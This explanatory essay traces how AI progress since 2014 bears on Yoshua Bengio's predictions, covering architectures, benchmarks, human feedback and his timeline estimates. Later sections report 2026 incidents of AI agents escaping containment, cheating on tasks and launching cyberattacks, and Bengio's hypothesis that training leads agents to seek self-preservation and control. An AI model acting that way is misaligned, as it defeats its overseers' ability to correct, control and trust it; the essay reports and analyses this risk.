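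Later that year Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence. In their design, the transformer, the program computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. During training, processing a position doesn't require the memory from the previous one, so chips can process a whole passage at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, and the stored keys and values take up more memory as the model writes.

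This drawback has brought recurrence back into use. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* describes models in which most of the layers that pass information between tokens are recurrent and a minority use attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists how many layers of each kind the largest of these models has.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 36 | 12 |
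| Kimi Linear (2025) | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 23 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 | 24 |

A recurrent layer in these models keeps a memory of fixed size. In the Qwen design, one learned gate controls how fast old contents fade, and another controls how strongly each new token changes the memory. The update has the same general form as in 2014, but it is simple enough for chips to process long stretches of training text in parallel.

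A fixed memory still cannot hold every earlier token separately, so designers keep some attention layers to look up earlier tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers also help determine what the attention layers look up. However, Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one team went back to ordinary attention because the more efficient layers gave poor accuracy in reasoning and in long conversations. Recurrent networks have lost the central place Bengio gave them in the AMA, but they again handle much of the processing in some leading open-weight models.

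### Pretraining and Bengio's doubt

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, combined the transformer with next-word prediction. It learned from about 7,000 unpublished books and then from a much smaller set of labelled examples for each task, and it beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. GPT-3, in 2020, could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This comes close to what Bengio had promised in August 2014.

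Google's BERT followed on 11 October 2018. It hides 15% of the tokens in a passage and learns to restore them from the words on both sides, much as a denoising autoencoder restores a damaged input. It represents the same word differently in different sentences, so "bank" near "river" differs from "bank" near "loan". This was a step closer to representing meaning than the single-word embeddings of 2014. BERT raised the best average on GLUE, a set of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5.

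Nine days later, the Lex Fridman Podcast released *Yoshua Bengio* (2018), an interview probably recorded before BERT appeared. In it, Bengio said the evidence indicated that purely unsupervised learning did not produce high-level representations as powerful as those from supervised learning. That was a fair description of image recognition at the time, but BERT largely overturned it for language. Although BERT still needed labelled examples to learn each final task, most of its ability came from unlabelled text.

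Bengio thought better training objectives would help more than new architectures or datasets. BERT's later success owed much to its training objective. But Bengio had in mind more ambitious systems that would learn about cause and effect by acting on the world. He thought networks needed good models of the world to really understand sentences.

### Can a machine answer any question about a paragraph?

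Two years after the AMA, Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that a machine would understand language when people could ask it any question about a paragraph and get a reasonable, human-like answer. He added, "We are still far from that." In the AMA, he had not said how to tell whether a machine represented meaning.

A few months later, researchers at Stanford released SQuAD, a benchmark close to this test. It contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. By October 2018, BERT scored 93.2 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 91.2 for people. But finding the right phrase in a paragraph is much easier than answering any question a person might ask. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, and the average score of 16 earlier systems fell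 from 75 to 36.

DROP, a benchmark from 2019, is harder because many of its questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from the passage. When it came out, the best existing system scored about 33, a new model released with it scored 47, and people scored about 96. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.2. Models were also answering questions about much longer texts. On LongBench v2, whose questions concern texts of up to two million words, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 57.7% correctly at the end of 2024, while human experts limited to 15 minutes per question answered 53.7% correctly. The leading models of 2026 meet Bengio's criterion in practice for ordinary paragraphs, although no benchmark can cover "any question".

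Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues make a strong case that it does not in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand a subject in familiar ways, which good questions can catch. A model's correct answers are much weaker evidence of understanding if the model goes wrong in ways that no person would. The models in the study defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

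Those models are now old, and newer ones may fail less often. The results reveal a weakness in the models more than in Bengio's criterion, since a person could ask about rhymes in a paragraph too. They show that the word "any" in the criterion matters, and that a high score on a fixed set of questions is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a deeper objection in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on text has access to the words but not to what speakers intend, so they argue that it cannot learn meaning, however fluent it becomes. This resembles Bengio's point about models of the world. The objection applies less well to current systems, many of which also learn from images and from the results of their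 own actions. A sceptic can still hold that no set of answers proves understanding, but in that case Bengio's test cannot settle the question.

### Human feedback and reinforcement learning

A model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers train it further. For InstructGPT, from 2022, OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second network to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to make the language model produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. This further training used only tens of thousands of prompts, compared with the hundreds of billions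 of tokens used in GPT-3's pretraining.

Some of the feedback can come from programs instead of people. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning, rewarding it for correct final answers and a required format, both of which a program could check. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But it started from a network that had already learned from trillions of tokens of text. Kimi K2 was also pretrained first. *Kimi K2* describes the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments.

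For DeepSeek-V3, at the end of 2024, all training after pretraining took about 0.2% as much chip time as pretraining itself. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a year later, the budget for this later training was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Unlabelled text still supplies most of what these models know, as Bengio expected, but their ability to follow instructions and reason through long problems depends heavily on feedback.

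## Bengio's estimates of the distance to human-level AI, 2014 to 2026

In the AMA answers quoted in print, Bengio named obstacles to human-level AI but gave no date for overcoming them, so this comparison relies on his statements elsewhere. Until 2022 he called human-level AI possible but far off, and usually refused to say how far. In 2023 he gave a range of 5 to 20 years.

### Far away, but nobody knew how far

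According to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), Bengio said in 2012 that every existing algorithm fell far short of a mouse's brain, but added, "Ask me again in 10 years." OpenAI released ChatGPT ten years later, in November 2022.

Mice came up again in January 2015, after Bill Gates expressed concern about superintelligence in his own Reddit AMA. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) collected replies from several researchers, including LeCun and Bengio. The article highlights an unattributed remark that even the intelligence of a mouse would be a baffling achievement in the near future, and that "we are far even from that". Because the remark is unattributed, it is better evidence of the mood among these researchers than of Bengio's own view.

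In January 2016, Bengio told Knight that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He said that results that looked magical had come from many years of small improvements, and that people underestimated how much science remained. He used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". When Knight asked whether AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control, Bengio answered that a machine has to acquire information from millions of examples, so it improves "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". He worried more about people misusing AI for war or manipulative advertising, and about job losses.

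Bengio did agree that researchers should discuss the long-term consequences. In a LessWrong forum post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) counted him among the sceptics about imminent catastrophe. David Krueger, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, wrote in the comments that he and Bengio had discussed the issue several times and that Bengio had "moved" on it since the Popular Science article.

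Interviewers repeatedly asked Bengio how long human-level AI would take. In 2017 he told Microsoft, which he was advising, that "no serious scientist should be giving you a straight answer". He said it might take five, 15 or 50 years, because the visible obstacles might be "a mountain hiding other mountains". He told Martin Ford, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that "we are far from human-level AI". In *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, Takahashi (2019) mentioned a DeepMind researcher who expected general intelligence in 20 or 30 years. Bengio replied, "How does he know?" and said it could take ten years or 100.

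He was more definite about what was missing. Psychologists distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Bengio told Takahashi that deep learning had made a lot of progress on System 1 but was clearly insufficient for higher-level cognition. Machines also lacked the common sense of a two-year-old or even a cat, and they did not understand cause and effect. He never doubted that people could build machines as intelligent as themselves, because he saw the brain as a machine whose principles researchers could work out.

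As late as 2022, Bengio rejected predictions of when AI would surpass human intelligence. The newspaper *La Presse* had published predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. In *Superintelligence*, Bengio replied that such forecasts had "no scientific basis" because research can stall for decades or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He was confident that AI could become smarter than people, but not that it could become far smarter, since many computing problems grow exponentially harder with size. He wanted governments to start regulating AI immediately because nobody knew how fast it would advance.

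### The revision of 2023

In August 2023, Bengio explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how he had changed his mind. He had first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still far from System 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him so much that he thought the best systems were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell a machine from a human.

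GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought the improvement probably came only from more computing power and longer training or better data, not from any fundamental change. He had also spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the reasoning they still lacked. If scale had closed so much of the gap and a plausible method existed for closing the rest, his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" no longer made sense. His new estimate for human-level AI was "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

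Bengio told Mohan (2024) on the podcast ACM ByteCast that researchers could use scaling laws to predict how much better a larger model would be at choosing the next word, but did not know how good it had to be before it could hold a conversation. He had thought that mastery of language might take "at least 10 years or several decades".

Bengio gave similar ranges for several targets. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, concerns superhuman AI. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July, concerns human-level AI.

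| Date | What Bengio was estimating | Estimate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Superhuman AI, which outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| July 2023 | Human-level AI, comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | None |
| August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |
| May 2024 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as competent as people at most or all cognitive tasks | A few years, or a couple of decades if progress is slower | None |

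*Time*'s 2023 profile of Bengio gives the same estimate of 5 to 20 years until AI outperforms people at all tasks, and reports that Hinton had separately reached the same figure.

These rough judgements don't fit together exactly, because Bengio was slightly less confident about human-level AI than about superhuman AI, which can't arrive any earlier. The overlap makes more sense given his belief, which he credited to Hinton, that superhuman AI would follow almost automatically from human-level AI. Computers can copy what one model has learned straight into another, while speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on a trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 13,000 years.

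Counted from 2023, the range runs from 2028 to 2043, so events up to December 2026 could not show it to be too early or too late. Bengio's accounts of his earlier estimate vary more. He described it as 20 to 100 years in the FAQ, as a few decades to a century in the Senate and as decades to centuries in August. In the interviews of 2017 and 2019, he had not ruled out five or ten years. He later remembered being more certain that human-level AI was distant than he had sounded at the time.

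The FAQ also shows why the date mattered to him. Bengio asked experts for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, which means that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
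- D: if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If all four probabilities were one half, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. If A's probability were only 5% and the others stayed the same, the risk would be about 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away can accept the rest of the argument and still see little danger this decade.

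Bengio told the Senate that it would be particularly worrying if human-level AI arrived within five years, because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare. He said that Hinton thought researchers probably already knew the necessary ingredients, while he and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. He added that a breakthrough on these could be close. From late 2024, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning supplied at least part of what he thought was missing.

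He expected harm from misuse sooner. In August 2023, he told a US government advisory group that misuse could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years (Bengio, 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). By the end of that period, in August 2026, the incidents that worried him most involved AI agents acting against their instructions rather than people misusing AI.

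### Risk without a date, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Bengio co-authored *A Definition of AGI* with a large group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities drawn from psychologists' research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. These scores predate the models of 2026.

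Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Its first full edition, in January 2025, concluded that AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This wide range is close to Bengio's 2017 position, although the experts now treated very fast progress as a serious possibility.

His own research has turned to safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $30 million. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes its central idea, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would help people understand things and would monitor AI agents that act in the world. In September 2026, LawZero had CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua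 Bengio* (2026).

The closest thing to a new forecast is in a 2026 Fortune article, which reports that Bengio expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years and warned people to prepare in case they came sooner. This forecast is about danger rather than when AI will match people at most tasks, and Bengio has argued since 2023 that a system could be dangerous before it reaches that level.

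Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, discusses incidents in which agents escaped containment, cheated on their tasks and launched cyberattacks. He hypothesises that this behaviour results from how developers train the agents. Pretraining gives a model more knowledge than any individual has, and reinforcement learning then makes it better at finding actions that achieve a goal. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent may come to behave as if it wanted both without being told to. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding such actions, so he expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change their training methods.

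Twelve days later he told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" but that the future was "uncertain and debated". *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* gives no date for human-level AI. He compared the situation to a car speeding blindly into dense fog. In November he told CBS News, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

### Self-improvement, mathematics and software in 2026

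Heads of leading AI companies addressed the same UN meeting. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings there that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, a possibility Bengio had played down to Knight ten years earlier.

Some evidence came in November 2026 from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

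Bengio's 2016 answer still describes fairly well how a single network learns. Training takes weeks or months and far more examples than a person needs. But he was thinking of a network improving itself through its own training, whereas the acceleration came from finished models that write code and help with experiments that lead to the next model. The image classifiers of 2016 could not help their designers this way. "Very specialized" is also no longer a good description, since the same models work on software, mathematics and biology.

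Some forecasts have shortened accordingly. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, a year before the earliest date in Bengio's range.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 bear directly on the gap Bengio had identified, because mathematical research requires long chains of deliberate reasoning. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In 2019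 Bengio had thought that ten more big challenges might stand between deep learning and human-level AI. AI achieved deliberate reasoning, at least in mathematics, less than a decade later.

Progress in software is easier to compare with ordinary work. The leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 test measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in the company's comparison. The test sets a high standard, but a programmer would not want half of their changes rejected.

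### Was the earlier caution reasonable?

The first argument in Bengio's defense is that the systems were weak. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he reminded senators that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Other specialists drew the same conclusion from the same evidence. In Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), a contributor enthusiastic about the new translation networks still considered supervised deep learning "far from achieving general intelligence".

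He was also right in 2016 that much science remained to be done. The transformer, large-scale pretraining on text and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models all came later. A prediction of human-level AI within five years of the Knight interview would have been wrong. He refused to give a date because unseen obstacles might lie behind the visible ones, and that reason applied equally to optimists and pessimists.

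But if nobody knows whether something will take five years or 50, the possibility of five has to be taken seriously. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2022 and 50% by 2040. Those odds would justify substantial work on safety. Bengio read Stuart Russell's book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, before its publication in 2019. By his own account, he understood the argument but still thought existential risk would matter only in the distant future.

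Comparisons with mice may have encouraged this. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out an argument that getting from a mouse to a human could be much harder than getting from an ordinary person to Einstein. AI might then look unimpressive for decades and pass through the whole human range in days. Go seemed to fit this pattern. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old, and by September 2015 none had beaten a professional in an even game. In the same week that Knight's interview with Bengio appeared, Google announced that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done so. The pattern is not universal, since chess programs took decades to improve from amateur to world champion.

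In an open letter to AI researchers in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) is harsher about himself. He writes that he fell into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. That explains why he did not examine the belief more closely, but the belief still fitted the evidence of 2016 fairly well. It fitted less well after 2020, when GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed that larger models kept improving and could pick up new tasks from a few examples. These results were a good reason to take early dates more seriously, though nobody could have used them to predict the date of ChatGPT.

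His refusal to name a year therefore holds up much better than his assumption that the danger was remote. By 2022 he had partly separated uncertainty about timing from that assumption, arguing that the unknown pace of progress was a reason to regulate immediately. His examples, however, were existing harms such as killer drones and biased decisions.

### Researchers who still expect a long wait

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun shares this doubt and argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works. He thinks human-level AI will need networks that learn from video and other sensory data and can predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta at the end of 2025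 to build such systems. Bengio had made much the same argument in 2018. According to Bengio's Senate testimony, LeCun also thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades, so he and Bengio may differ more about the method than about the date.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and must learn from experience where they can trust it. Their argument is mostly about adoption, so it could be right even if a laboratory built human-level AI soon.

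After the results of 2026, sceptics still have one good argument about capability, which is that AI could progress much faster on work a computer can check than on everything else. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so developers can reward correct answers automatically and set thousands of agents to work on the same problem. Nobody can check a business strategy or a child's upbringing that way, and METR's finding also concerned well-specified tasks.

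That is a stronger reason to expect uneven progress than to expect a long wait. AI research includes a lot of checkable work, so systems that excel at such work can help researchers look for solutions to the remaining problems, including the poor long-term memory that lowered GPT-5's score. The sceptics' case depends on those problems staying unsolved for decades despite that help, though mathematicians had also worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades.
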